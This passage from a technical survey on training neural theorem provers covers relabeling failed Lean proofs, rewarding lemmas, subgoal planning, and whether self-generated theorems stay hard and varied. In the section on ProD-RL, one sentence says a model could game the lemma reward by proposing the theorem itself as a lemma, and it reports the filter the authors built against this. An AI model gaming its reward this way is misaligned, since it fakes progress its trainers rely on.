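A failed proof can give a Lean prover new training theorems, which would otherwise have to come from a generator or from translated textbooks. But these theorems are harder to extract than in most of the systems described so far, because most Lean tactics work backward from the goal. A failed Lean proof therefore leaves mostly unproved goals, rather than the proved facts that a failed forward search leaves.

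A subgoal that the failed attempt closed completely can become a training theorem, and so can an intermediate statement that has its own correct proof. Lean proofs introduce these intermediate statements with the keyword "have".

### What backward steps leave behind

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022) illustrates backward proving with the statement that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic "induction k" replaces this goal with two subgoals. The base case, n + 0 ≤ m + 0, follows from the assumption n ≤ m. The inductive case requires proving n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1 from n + k ≤ m + k.

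If the prover runs out of time right after applying induction, it has shown only that the two subgoals together imply the original goal, and has proved no new fact about numbers. If it proves the base case before it stops, that case is a reached theorem: if n ≤ m, then n + 0 ≤ m + 0.

A backward step can also turn a true goal into a false one. To prove "P or Q", a prover may choose to prove P, and it will get stuck if only Q is true. Lample and colleagues note that this happens often and wastes much of the search. An open goal may therefore be false, so a program cannot store it as a theorem without a proof.

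One advantage of closed subgoals is that they can yield inductive proofs, which are rare among Minimo's relabeled proofs. In Lean, a closed subgoal's proof includes every step below it, even backward steps such as induction. If a prover splits "P and Q", proves P by induction and then fails on Q, P is still a theorem with a complete inductive proof.

Some subgoals depend on each other because they share a placeholder, which Lean calls a metavariable. Suppose the goal is to find a natural number greater than 3 and less than 5. The prover can write the number as ?x and try to prove ?x > 3 and ?x < 5. If it proves ?x > 3 by setting ?x to 10, the remaining subgoal becomes 10 < 5 and the attempt fails. The theorem it did prove is 10 > 3, so the program must replace ?x with 10 before storing it.

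Each closed subgoal from a failed proof needs a second check, as other relabeled proofs do. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of language-model provers, that a tactic may be an untrusted program. Lean accepts a theorem only after its kernel, the core that checks proofs, has approved the finished proof. A failed attempt has no finished proof, so the simplest solution is to write out each closed subgoal as a separate theorem and submit that to Lean.

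The pieces are easier to find with some provers than with others. NanoProof keeps its goals in a search tree, so a program can look up which ones are closed. Many language models write a whole proof without receiving the intermediate proof states, so a program has to extract the pieces from the text. Failed proofs often contain something to extract. *MathAdv* (2026) reports that many failed Lean proofs start with a reasonable mathematical idea but then omit a necessary step, use an unsuitable tactic or cite a lemma that doesn't exist.

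### A failed proof with one correct lemma

Suppose a language model writes this proof:

```lean
theorem original (a b : ℕ) (h₁ : a ≤ b) (h₂ : 0 < a) :
    a * a < b * b := by
  have h₃ : a * a ≤ b * b := Nat.mul_le_mul h₁ h₁
  have h₄ : a * a ≠ b * b := by omega
  exact Nat.lt_of_le_of_ne h₃ h₄
```

The goal is to prove that if a ≤ b and a is positive, then a² < b². The proof first shows that a² ≤ b², using a library theorem about multiplying inequalities. The next step is that a² ≠ b², and it relies on "omega", a tactic for simple arithmetic, to prove it. The last line combines the two statements.

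Lean rejects the proof at h₄. No other tactic would work either, because a and b may be equal, in which case the original goal is false. But the proof of h₃ is correct, and a program can turn it into a separate theorem:

```lean
theorem reached (a b : ℕ) (h₁ : a ≤ b) :
    a * a ≤ b * b :=
  Nat.mul_le_mul h₁ h₁
```

The new theorem must include h₁, because a² ≤ b² is false for a = 2 and b = 1. It doesn't need h₂, which the proof of h₃ never used.

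The last line is also worth keeping because it proves a conditional theorem: if a² ≤ b² and a² ≠ b², then a² < b². Similarly, any backward proof with open goals shows that those goals together imply the original one. However, an open goal may contradict the other hypotheses, which would make the conditional theorem true but useless.

Original goals are often false because the problem was mistranslated into Lean. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) reports that when people checked a sample of unsolved problems from an existing collection of Lean statements, more than 80% were incorrect translations of the intended problem. Relabeling can still recover correct lemmas from attempts at such statements, although the lemmas may be worthless if the translation error made the hypotheses contradict each other.

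### Training on every solved goal

Lample and colleagues tested HyperTree Proof Search, a backward search method, in Lean, Metamath and Equations, a small system they built for proving mathematical identities. The method builds a graph of every goal it reaches. A goal counts as solved if some tactic closes it or replaces it only with solved goals.

The policy's only input is the current goal, so a solved subgoal and the tactic that worked on it already form a correct training example. The program only has to decide which examples to keep, without replacing a goal in the policy's input.

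Lample and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them. The table shows the percentage of Metamath theorems proved in at least one of eight searches and the percentage of Equations identities proved at any time during training.

| Examples used to train the policy | Metamath, validation | Metamath, test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often-visited goals, solved or not | 51.6 | 54.4 | 37.5 |
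| All proofs of the original goal | 57.4 | 54.8 | 37.5 |
| Shortest proof of the original goal | 68.6 | 57.4 | 71.3 |
| All proofs of every solved goal | 61.2 | 57.2 | 40.6 |
| Shortest proof of every solved goal | 65.0 | 58.8 | 78.1 |

Using every solved goal raised the number of identities proved in Equations from 114 to 125 out of 160. In Metamath, accuracy fell by 3.6 points on the validation theorems, which the system could also attempt during training, but rose by 1.4 points on the test theorems, which it could not.

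The difference may come from how strong each prover was at the start. In Equations, the policy had learned from random synthetic theorems much simpler than the target identities, and without further training it never proved more than 36% of them. Solved subgoals could then make up for the lack of complete proofs. In Metamath, the policy had learned from human proofs and could already prove 61% of the validation theorems. This explanation would fit the results of Aygün and colleagues, whose relabeling helped most where learning from finished proofs had stalled.

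Choosing the shortest proofs mattered much more than adding solved subgoals. In Equations, it raised the success rate for solved goals from 40.6% to 78.1%. The first proof that a search finds often contains unnecessary steps, and a policy that imitates the proof learns them too. Kripner and Straka remove such steps by deleting tactics one at a time and checking whether the rest of the proof still works. In one training run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

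These results are only indirect evidence about failed proofs. "Every solved goal" includes side branches of successful searches, so it is unclear how much the failed searches contributed. Lample and colleagues also didn't run this comparison in Lean, where experiments take much more processor time.

### Rewarding lemmas when the theorem fails

*Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* (Dong, Mahankali and Ma, 2024) describes ProD-RL, a system that trains a language model on the lemmas it proves even when it fails to prove the main theorem. ProD-RL writes proofs in Isabelle instead of Lean, but proofs in both languages can state intermediate facts explicitly.

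While writing a proof, the model can propose a lemma, use it immediately and prove it separately. In one example, the theorem was about the size of a set after adding an element x. The model proposed one lemma for when x is already in the set, so the size stays the same, and another for when x is new, so the size grows by one. The theorem followed from these two lemmas. The model can also propose further lemmas while proving a lemma, so the whole proof forms a tree.

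Dong and colleagues call a proof locally correct if Isabelle accepts it assuming the proposed lemmas, and globally correct if the model has also proved all those lemmas. Every globally correct part of the tree earns a reward of 1, even if the main theorem remains unproved. They describe this as a form of hindsight experience replay. Unlike in Minimo, the program doesn't have to choose a new goal afterwards, because the model stated each lemma as a separate goal before trying to prove it.

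The system also learns from proofs that depend on unproved lemmas. A locally correct proof of length h that uses the lemmas l₁, …, lₖ gets the training weight

γʰ · V(l₁) · … · V(lₖ)

Here γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that favors short proofs, and V(l) is the value function's estimate of the chance that the model can prove lemma l. If the estimates in the Lean example were 0.95 for h₃ and 0.05 for h₄, the proof of the original goal would get a weight of about 0.05 before the adjustment for length. The system also trains on a copy of each such proof that lists the lemmas as assumptions, much like the conditional theorem above.

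Without filtering, the model could easily exploit this reward by proposing the theorem itself as a lemma, which would make the main proof trivially correct. Dong and colleagues therefore discard any example in which a proposed lemma directly implies the theorem. They also delete lemmas that the proof doesn't need.

They trained the model on theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large library of human-written Isabelle proofs. Proofs of lemmas outside this dataset made up 37.7% of the system's training buffer. They then tested the model on theorems from other files in the archive and from files added after April 2023. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved within 16 attempts.

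| Model | Archive test set | Newer files |
|---|---|---|
| No lemma proposals, before reinforcement learning | 43.4 | 39.4 |
| No lemma proposals, after reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 37.7 |
| Lemma proposals, before reinforcement learning | 40.8 | 36.5 |
| Lemma proposals, after reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 39.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model that proposed lemmas by 4.7 points on the archive test set and 3.0 points on the newer files, but made the model without lemmas slightly worse. This is good evidence that the lemmas supplied useful training examples.

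The overall benefit is smaller, because learning to propose lemmas initially lowered the model's accuracy. Compared with the best model that didn't propose lemmas, ProD-RL gained 2.1 points on the archive test set and only 0.1 on the newer files. Most of the gain came from theorems whose human proofs used at most two levels of lemmas. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from rewarding lemmas after a failed proof, because the models without lemmas couldn't break a theorem into parts.

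Some of the new lemmas only rephrased existing ones. Dong and colleagues suggest that these may still help as extra practice, even though they aren't useful for proving new theorems.

### Subgoals planned in advance

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) also breaks Lean theorems into parts, but plans the parts before searching for a proof. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, writes an outline as a series of "have" statements, each with "sorry" in place of its proof. A smaller prover then tries to replace each "sorry" with a proof.

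The program turns each subgoal into two training problems. Both keep the hypotheses of the original theorem, and one also adds the earlier subgoals as premises. If the proof above had been such an outline, h₄ would become one problem with the hypotheses a ≤ b and 0 < a, and another with a² ≤ b² as well. The extra premises let the prover build on earlier results, but if an earlier subgoal is false, the new problem has a false premise.

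These subgoals enter the training set as problems to attempt, and the prover may never prove them, whereas theorems that a failed search reached already have proofs. The two approaches overlap when a plan fails but the prover proves some of its subgoals, because training on those proofs has much the same effect as Dong and colleagues' reward for lemmas.

Planning can also lead to a proof of the original theorem. For hundreds of problems that the smaller prover could not solve in one piece, it proved every subgoal. Ren and colleagues combined these into full proofs and used them to prepare the final model for reinforcement learning, where the model earns a reward only if Lean accepts the whole proof.

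The largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 82.4% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of competition and course problems, in up to 32 attempts each. But the model was also very large and trained on several other sources of data, so this score doesn't show how much the subgoals helped.

*Spark-Prover-X1* (2025) produced more than four million formal statements, but its provers could prove only about half. For the rest, a language model writes a plan and divides it into subgoals. The training example joins the code for these subgoals and leaves a "sorry" in place of the final step.

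Lin and colleagues collect the goals that remain open in the failed proof. The Lean tactic `extract_goal` writes out an open goal with its hypotheses as a separate statement. Because the statement may be false, they also add its negation to the training problems. For h₄, the negation would be that there are numbers a and b with 0 < a ≤ b and a² = b², which is true because a = b = 1 satisfies both conditions.

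This is nearly the reverse of relabeling, which would keep h₃ and discard h₄. An open goal gives the prover a statement it has not yet proved, but no proof to imitate. Both methods could be used on the same failed proof, since they keep different parts of it.

### Proven lemmas in other Lean provers

Recent Lean provers also use proven lemmas without making them new goals. *Seed-Prover* (2025) encourages its model to write lemmas before the main proof, but rewards it only for proving the whole statement. During training, the prompt may include lemmas the model has proved, lemmas it failed to prove and earlier failed attempts. The model thus learns to use a proven lemma in another attempt at the same theorem.

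*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* comes closer to Dong and colleagues' method. It trains a model to write proofs with lemmas and treats these lemmas as synthetic data created during training. The paper reports that proving theorems this way helps when ordinary reinforcement learning stops improving the model. The method would count as relabeling if it also trains on lemmas from failed proofs.

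### Other ways to learn from failure

A system can also use a failed proof without extracting a theorem from it. When a proof fails, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* penalizes the steps before the first error less than the error and everything after it. In the Lean example, the line for h₃ would still get the smaller penalty, although it is a complete proof of a true statement. The last line would get the full penalty because it comes after the error.

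With 64 attempts per problem, this training raised the success rate of an STP model on MiniF2F from 56.7% to 59.2%. On ProofNet, another benchmark, the rate hardly changed, going from 19.1% to 19%.

HyperTree Proof Search trains its value function on failures as well. The target is 1 for solved goals, 0 for goals where no suggested tactic works, and the search's own estimate of the chance of success for the rest. Lample and colleagues also tried a target of 0 for every unsolved goal. In Equations, this lowered the success rate from 78.1% to 63.1%, slightly below the 65.6% they got without any value function. In Metamath, it made little difference.

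Another option is to show the model its failed proof and ask it to try again. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested this on difficult MiniF2F problems with two language models, without training them further. The table shows how many problems each model solved within four attempts.

| What the prompt adds to the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 problems) |
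|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Both, plus the model's own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Both, plus the failed proof and Lean's error message | 40 | 12 |
| Both, plus a failed proof of a different theorem | 42 | 33 |

Adding a model's own failed proof to the prompt cut each model's successes by about half or more. One likely reason is that the models copied the failed proof. Qwen repeated it in 16.6% of its attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. When the prompt instead contained a failed proof of a different theorem, the models almost never reproduced their own earlier proof, and they solved about as many problems as they did with no failed proof in the prompt.

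Adding Lean's error message recovered most of the lost performance for Qwen, mainly where the failed proof used outdated Lean 3 syntax, but it didn't help DeepSeek-Prover. For both models, simply asking for a complete proof worked at least as well as showing the failed proof and the error.

The prompt in this experiment pairs the failed proof with the goal it failed to prove, so the experiment does not test relabeling, despite the word "hindsight" in its title. It also provides little evidence about models trained to correct their mistakes. Lin and colleagues trained such a model, and two rounds of correction raised its MiniF2F success rate from 88.1% to 90.4%, though some of that gain may come from the additional attempts.

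*Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes the same tendency to repeat failed proofs. Its optional "failure memory" detects when the prover returns to an earlier state. It then adds to the prompt a short record of the dead end and the changes that led to it, to encourage the model to try something different.

Simon and colleagues use hindsight in another sense. They give a language model a problem and a known solution, and the model works out the idea behind the solution by writing a detailed plan and then condensing it into broader ideas. The same model also learns to predict such ideas from the problem alone and to turn them into proofs.

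To select good plans, the model can write several for the same solved problem, then attempt the proof with each plan but without the known solution. The program keeps the plan that most often leads to a proof, if it succeeds often enough. The method produces plans for existing theorems rather than new theorems, and it can't start from a failed proof because it needs a correct solution. A relabeled theorem comes with a correct proof, so it could serve as one of the solved problems. Simon and colleagues have implemented their method for Lean but have not yet tested it.

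## Do the training theorems stay difficult?

Relabeling can keep supplying useful training data only if its theorems get harder as the prover improves. The most direct evidence comes from Minimo, because Poesia and colleagues tracked the difficulty of its conjectures over five rounds of training, with and without relabeling.

### Difficulty for a fixed policy and for the current one

Minimo measures difficulty by the log-likelihood of a proof under the current policy. The policy changes in every round, so Poesia and colleagues plotted two sets of curves.

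For the first set of curves, the same saved policy scores the proofs from every round, so any change in the scores must come from the proofs. Difficulty should rise throughout training. For the second set, each round's policy scores that round's proofs. These curves should stay roughly level, with the conjectures getting harder about as fast as the prover improves.

A level curve for the current policy could also mean that nothing is improving, so it takes both sets to tell the possible outcomes apart:

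| What happens during training | Difficulty for the fixed policy | Difficulty for the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures and prover improve together | Rises | Stays level |
| Only the prover improves | Stays level | Falls |
| Neither improves | Stays level | Stays level |
| Conjectures become trivial | Falls | Falls |

Bailey and colleagues deliberately produced the second outcome in Lean. They stopped training their conjecturer but kept training the prover on the conjecturer's problems. The prover trained only on problems it solved in at most half of its attempts, and fewer of these remained as it mastered what the conjecturer could write.

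Minimo's curves cover only the conjectures the prover proved, because computing a log-likelihood requires a proof. They leave out any true conjecture that needs more than the 1,000 expansions allowed per search, which limits how difficult a round can appear. The curves also measure the reached theorems only indirectly, through the conjectures Minimo writes after training on them.

### What happened without relabeling

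With relabeling, Minimo showed the first pattern in all three domains. The proofs became less likely under the fixed policy, while their difficulty for the current policy stayed roughly constant. Without relabeling, the conjectures it could prove became easy and stayed that way.

Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of proofs at the start. The prover proves only 20 to 40 of the first 200 conjectures (10–20%), so without relabeling the conjecturer gets two to four statements labeled hard. Relabeling adds theorems from the 160 to 180 failed searches.

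The shortage may also explain why the conjectures stay easy. The first proofs come from a nearly random policy, so they mostly prove very simple statements. A conjecturer trained on these statements writes more like them, and the prover then gets better at proving that kind. The labels don't break the cycle, because they only rank the statements within a round.

Aygün and colleagues saw a different kind of stall on TPTP, where the set of problems was fixed and a prover without relabeling stopped finding new proofs. Minimo generates its own problems, so it can keep finding new proofs without improving.

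The comparison does not show whether the conjecturer's lack of examples is the main cause, because relabeling also helps the policy, and switching it off removes both benefits. A run that relabeled for only one of the two would show whether it is.

### When a higher success rate is a bad sign

Poesia and colleagues also report the share of conjectures that the prover proved in each round. In arithmetic, this share rises *without* relabeling, but the rise isn't a sign of progress because many of the conjectures are trivial. For example, "for every natural number n, if n = 1, then 0 = 0" is just 0 = 0 with an assumption that the proof never uses.

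The share of conjectures that are proved equals the share that are true multiplied by the share of true ones that the prover can prove. A result of 15% could mean that 30% are true and the prover proves half of them, or that 90% are true and it proves a sixth. The share can therefore rise because the conjecturer writes fewer false statements, because the prover improves, or because the statements get easier. In arithmetic without relabeling, it rose at least partly because the statements got easier.

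Unused assumptions can also make a trivial theorem look harder than it is. Each one gives the policy more facts to apply steps to. An untrained policy spreads its probability over all the available steps, so the right step gets a smaller share even though the proof is no harder to understand. The theorem 0 = 0 with unused assumptions added could be labeled hard, at least until the policy learns to ignore them.

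Bailey and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a much larger system. One version of their conjecturer produced far more problems that the prover could learn from, but the prover solved slightly fewer of the target problems, so the number of solvable problems is a poor measure of whether they are worth solving.

### Does log-likelihood measure difficulty?

The difficulty curves use a proof's log-likelihood to measure how difficult it is. To check this measure, Poesia and colleagues compared the log-likelihoods of proofs with the number of search iterations it took to find them. Less likely proofs took more iterations to find.

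Some such relationship is expected, because a prover that sampled whole proofs from its policy would need 1/p attempts on average to find a proof with probability p. Minimo's tree search is more efficient, since it can return to a promising state without starting over, but the same policy still guides it. The test therefore supports log-likelihood as a measure of difficulty for Minimo's prover. It can't show that the same theorems would be hard for a person or for a prover with a different policy.

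The larger problem is that the measure also rates longer proofs as more difficult, and it can give the same score to proofs of equal length that are difficult in different ways. Suppose the policy gives one step of a ten-step proof a probability of 0.01 and the other nine 0.9 each, while in a second ten-step proof it gives every step about 0.57. Both proofs have a log-likelihood of about −5.55, but the difficulty of the first comes mostly from one step, while that of the second is spread evenly over all ten.

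Dividing by the number of steps would remove the reward for length but still give these two proofs the same score. The probability of the least likely step would distinguish them but leave out the rest of the proof. No single number measures both how long a proof is and how surprising its best idea is, so reporting several would help.

Proof length affects the fixed-policy curves most. Suppose the fixed policy is close to random and chooses among ten steps at each point. Every step, clever or routine, then has a probability of about 0.1, and a proof with k steps has a log-likelihood of about −2.3k. The curve therefore mostly shows average proof length.

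### Deeper theorems or longer ones?

The proofs did get longer. In the group domain, the average proof grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. For the near-random policy just described, the increase in average length would lower the log-likelihood from about −6.1 to −11.5, even if no individual step became harder.

Finding longer proofs is a real achievement for Minimo, because it can't store lemmas and has to find every step in one search. With ten choices at each step, there are 10,000 possible sequences of four steps and a billion of nine. But a long proof can still consist of a short argument repeated several times.

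One of the group statements that Poesia and colleagues discuss concerns powers of an inverse, where it is easy to make proofs longer. A simple illustration is the theorem (x⁻¹)² · x² = 1, where multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Written out, the left side is x⁻¹ · x⁻¹ · x · x. The proof cancels the middle pair, drops the resulting 1, and cancels the remaining pair, which takes three steps if regrouping isn't counted. The third power takes five steps and the fifth takes nine, as many as Minimo's longest group proof. But anyone who understands the proof for the second power already knows how to write the one for the fifth.

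The deeper theorem is the general law that (x⁻¹)ⁿ · xⁿ = 1 for every n. Its proof uses induction to replace the separate calculations for each n with one argument. Like other theorems that need induction, it is unlikely to come from relabeling in Minimo. A search that reaches the law for n = 2, 3, 4 and 5 produces four theorems of increasing difficulty by the log-likelihood measure, but they all use the same idea.

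The current-policy curves are better evidence against mere repetition. Once a policy has learned a routine pattern, it gives each step a high probability. If that probability is 0.95, nine steps have a log-likelihood of only −0.46, so the theorem no longer looks hard. A conjecturer that only added repetitions would therefore have to add a great many to keep the current-policy curve level. The proofs grew only from about three steps to five, so the later theorems probably contain at least some choices that the policy hadn't yet learned. The curves don't show whether a mathematician would call those choices deep.

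### Why searches reach easy theorems

Relabeling is also biased towards easy theorems. A search spends most of its time on steps to which its policy assigns high probability, so it mostly reaches theorems whose proofs consist of such steps.

A simple model shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose a prover makes 200 independent attempts, and each has probability p of producing a proof of a particular theorem along the way. The chance that at least one does is

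1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰

This is about 87% for p = 0.01 and about 2% for p = 0.0001. The first theorem is therefore likely to enter the training data, but the second will almost certainly be left out, even though it may be the one the prover needs to practice.

Real searches are less predictable than this. Minimo's search gives a bonus to rarely visited states, so it reaches states the policy would seldom choose. Relabeling also changes the policy's input goal. A policy may give certain steps a high probability when the goal is 2 + 1 = 0 but a low probability when the goal is 2 + 1 = 3. Such a theorem is especially useful for training because it is still hard to prove on purpose, even though the search reached it easily by accident.

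The bias toward easy theorems also changes with the policy. An improved prover may easily reach theorems that were out of its reach two rounds earlier, so reached theorems can become steadily harder for a fixed policy while remaining fairly easy for the current one. Dong and Ma object that reached theorems are most likely easier than the statements a prover attempts. That is probably true of the typical reached theorem at any given moment, but it doesn't imply that the theorems stop getting harder.

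The bias is most extreme in the propositional prover that Ota and colleagues built. The first action of every run reaches an axiom or a stored lemma, which counts as a theorem, so a training round of 8,192 runs reaches at least 8,192 theorems that the prover already had. Two features of the method limit this bias. A theorem reached after t actions supplies t training examples, so a seven-action proof counts seven times as much as an axiom. The method also draws goals uniformly, so a theorem doesn't become a more frequent goal just because many runs reach it.

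### Selecting for difficulty

Minimo and Ota and colleagues' prover both try to counter the bias by picking out difficult theorems. Minimo uses its hard label, and Ota and colleagues use a reprovability score, which is less affected by proof length. No run can exceed seven actions, so a theorem can't get a low score just by having a 50-step proof. It scores low only if the policy repeatedly fails to assemble it from a few pieces. But each generation has its own policy, so scores from different generations have no common scale. Ota and colleagues report that the number of theorems grows from one generation to the next, which does not show whether the theorems also get harder.

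Neither remedy does much to change the policy's training data. Minimo's labels change what the conjecturer writes, and the reprovability score changes what enters the lemma library, but the policy still imitates proofs of easy theorems as well as hard ones. Bailey and colleagues address this more directly by leaving out problems that the prover solves more than half the time.

They also reward their conjecturer on a partly absolute scale. If the prover solves a fraction s of its attempts at a problem, the conjecturer's reward for difficulty is 1 − s. The reward drops to zero if the prover never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. With eight attempts, the reward is 7/8 for a problem solved once and zero for a problem solved every time. A round of statements like 0 = 0 would therefore earn no reward, whereas Minimo's ranking would still label a tenth of them as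 hard.

This reward has its own weakness, because it depends on the prover giving varied answers. When Bailey and colleagues tried a training method that made the prover nearly deterministic, the prover solved most problems either every time or never. Almost every problem therefore earned zero reward, and the conjecturer had nothing to learn from. Log-likelihood may have a similar weakness, since an overconfident policy gives its top-ranked steps probabilities close to 1 and all others close to 0.

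Even with a varied prover, a conjecturer that saw an unsolved problem and was rewarded only for difficulty eventually wrote statements with conclusions nearly ten times as long as those of the target problems, often with many alternatives joined by "or". Adding a language model that scored each statement for relevance and clarity prevented this. It also raised the estimated share of target problems that the prover would eventually solve from 65.5% to 67.1%, a small gain given that the estimate varied by about 1.1%.

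Showing the conjecturer an unsolved problem made more difference. Without such a problem, the system trained with the difficulty reward did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the target problems. This matters for relabeling because a prover like Aygün and colleagues' directs all its searches, including those that fail, at given theorems. Minimo tries to prove statements it invented, so selecting for difficulty doesn't keep its theorems close to mathematics that people care about. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* addresses this by instead rewarding Minimo's theorems for their effect on later proofs.

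### Five rounds and three seeds

Minimo had only three runs with relabeling and three without it in each domain. If relabeling had no effect, all three runs with it would beat all three without it one time in 20 in a single domain, and one time in 8,000 in all three domains. Agreement between logic, arithmetic and groups is therefore much more convincing than the result in any one domain, and lucky seeds are an unlikely explanation for the benefit of relabeling. Three runs are too few to estimate the size of that benefit precisely.

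Five rounds are enough to show that relabeling gets Minimo past its early shortage of proofs, but too few to show that difficulty keeps rising. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, which lasted about 200 rounds, the conjecturer without a quality check collapsed into long, convoluted statements only after about 4 million model outputs, more than 60 rounds into training, so a five-round run would have missed the problem. Minimo's model is far smaller and its rounds are different, so the same collapse might come sooner, later or not at all. Finding out would take a much longer run, with difficulty reported per step as well as in total.

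## Do the training theorems stay varied?

The theorems a search reaches can keep getting harder but still use the same few ideas. In arithmetic, a search can prove 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4. All three have the same three-step proof, which applies the second axiom for addition, applies the first, and replaces one expression with another. A program that continued to 1,000 + 1 = 1,001 would have a thousand distinct training theorems that all use the same proof idea.

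Once the policy has learned the pattern, it learns almost nothing from the other proofs, yet they take the place of better examples in training. If the collection also held 50 theorems with other ideas, drawing training proofs at random would pick one of them only about 5% of the time.

### What simple filters catch and miss

Each of the three relabeling systems has a simple rule that limits repetition. Minimo drops duplicates of earlier statements, Ota and colleagues drop special cases of other theorems, and Aygün and colleagues sample goals by clause size. The table shows how each rule, used alone, would treat some newly reached theorems.

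| New theorem | Exact-duplicate filter | Special-case filter | Sampling by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2, when the collection already has it | Drops it | Drops it | Favors it |
| 5 + 0 = 5, when the collection has n + 0 = n | Keeps it | Drops it | Favors it |
| 2 + 1 = 3, when the collection has 1 + 1 = 2 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Favors it |
| "If n = 1, then 0 = 0", when the collection has 0 = 0 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Favors it |
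| A theorem with 300 symbols and a new proof idea | Keeps it | Keeps it | Rarely picks it |

The special-case filter would catch both 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3 if the search had also reached the general law that n + 1 is the successor of n. But a search that deals only with particular numbers never reaches that law, so the filter has nothing to compare the two equations with. Sampling by size doesn't compare theorems at all, and it can pass over a long theorem that contains a new idea.

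Theorems reached in the same search are also often related. The search for 2 + 1 = 0 in the earlier example reached four theorems, and two of them were steps in the proof of a third. A thousand theorems from a thousand searches are therefore likely to be more varied than a thousand from ten searches.

A stricter filter might test whether two statements are logically equivalent. This is useless for theorems, because the axioms already imply both statements, which makes 1 + 1 = 2 equivalent to every other theorem of arithmetic. The test does make sense for definitions, but it can take too much computation. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that invents definitions and conjectures, in which checking all the definitions for equivalence became impractical as the collection grew.

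*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) suggests a more useful criterion, which counts a theorem as new if it isn't easy to prove from what the system has already learned. This rules out 5 + 0 = 5, which follows from n + 0 = n in one step. Whether it rules out 2 + 1 = 3 depends on whether "learned" covers only earlier statements or also their proofs. Having the statement 1 + 1 = 2 available doesn't shorten the proof, but a policy that has trained on the *proof* of 1 + 1 = 2 will probably find the same steps again. A good test of similarity therefore has to consider the prover as well as the statements.

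### Chen and Li's theorem graph

Chen and Li define similarity in this way. They study self-play, in which a conjecturer proposes theorems for a prover and both improve together, and they represent all theorems as the nodes of a graph. The success rate s(x, f) is the probability that prover f writes a correct proof of theorem x in one attempt. An edge may join theorems x and y only if

|s(x, f) − s(y, f)| ≤ p/2

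for every prover f in some class, such as language models of a given design. Here p is a fixed threshold between 0 and 1. An edge means that any prover in the class does about equally well on both theorems, and not that one follows from the other. 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3 are plausible neighbors.

A prover knows a theorem if its success rate on it is at least p. Its expanded set contains the theorems it knows and every theorem within τ edges of one of them in the theorem graph. Chen and Li define the diversity of the prover's knowledge as the size of this expanded set, because the prover may be able to use τ steps of reasoning to reduce a theorem τ edges away to one it knows. In their example, two provers each know six theorems in a graph with two clusters. One prover's theorems all lie in the same cluster, while the other's lie in both, so the second prover has a larger expanded set.

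Each round of self-play in their model has three steps:

1. Train the prover on the current theorems and their proofs.
2. Pick one of these theorems and move to a random neighbor. This is the conjecturer's whole job.
3. If the prover's success rate on the neighbor is at least p/2, find a proof and add the neighbor to the next round's training theorems. Otherwise, pick again.

If p is 0.6, the neighbors of a known theorem have success rates of at least 0.3. Ten attempts at such a neighbor produce at least one correct proof about 97% of the time.

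### When the number of known theorems grows exponentially

Chen and Li prove that this loop makes the number of known theorems grow exponentially, under five assumptions:

1. The program starts with some theorems and their proofs, such as elementary-school problems.
2. Given enough training theorems from some distribution, the program can train a prover that knows at least a share 1 − ε of that distribution.
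3. Neighboring theorems have success rates within p/2 of each other, for every prover in the class.
4. A program can list the neighbors of any theorem.
5. The graph is infinite, each theorem has finitely many neighbors, and every finite set of theorems has many edges leading out of it.

For a conjecturer that picks neighbors uniformly, the fifth assumption means that there is a constant κ that works for every finite set. If you add up the number of neighbors of each theorem in the set, the total must be at most κ times the number of edges that leave the set. With high probability, the number of theorems the prover knows after t rounds is then at least

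C × ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ

where C depends on the starting theorems and the graph. This grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²).

For example, suppose the graph is an infinite tree in which every theorem has three neighbors. A connected set of n theorems has 3n neighbors, counting repeats, and n + 2 edges leading out of it, so κ = 3 is large enough. The training error ε must then stay below 1/18, or about 5.6%. If ε is 1%, the guaranteed minimum grows by about 10% per round and doubles every seven or eight rounds.

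The chain 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on fails the fifth assumption if each theorem's only neighbors are the ones before and after it. A set of consecutive theorems has at most two edges leading out of it, however many theorems it contains, so no fixed κ is large enough. Starting from 1 + 1 = 2, a thousand rounds of single steps can reach at most 1,001 theorems.

### Why growth does not imply variety

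Exponential growth in the number of theorems doesn't guarantee variety. Barkeshli and colleagues give a deliberately silly example that joins every pair of k starting statements with "and", then does the same with the new statements. Ignoring small factors, the number of statements goes from k to k², k⁴ and k⁸. Ten starting theorems become about 100 million in three rounds, but nobody would learn anything from them beyond the original ten.

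Under the fifth assumption, every finite set of theorems has many neighbors outside it, so growth and variety go together by Chen and Li's definition. But the assumption rules out dense clusters with few links between them, and real theorems may form such clusters. For example, routine sums might be in one cluster and facts about divisibility in another. A prover could then keep learning theorems in one cluster while the conjecturer almost never led it to the other.

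### Measuring the diversity of training theorems

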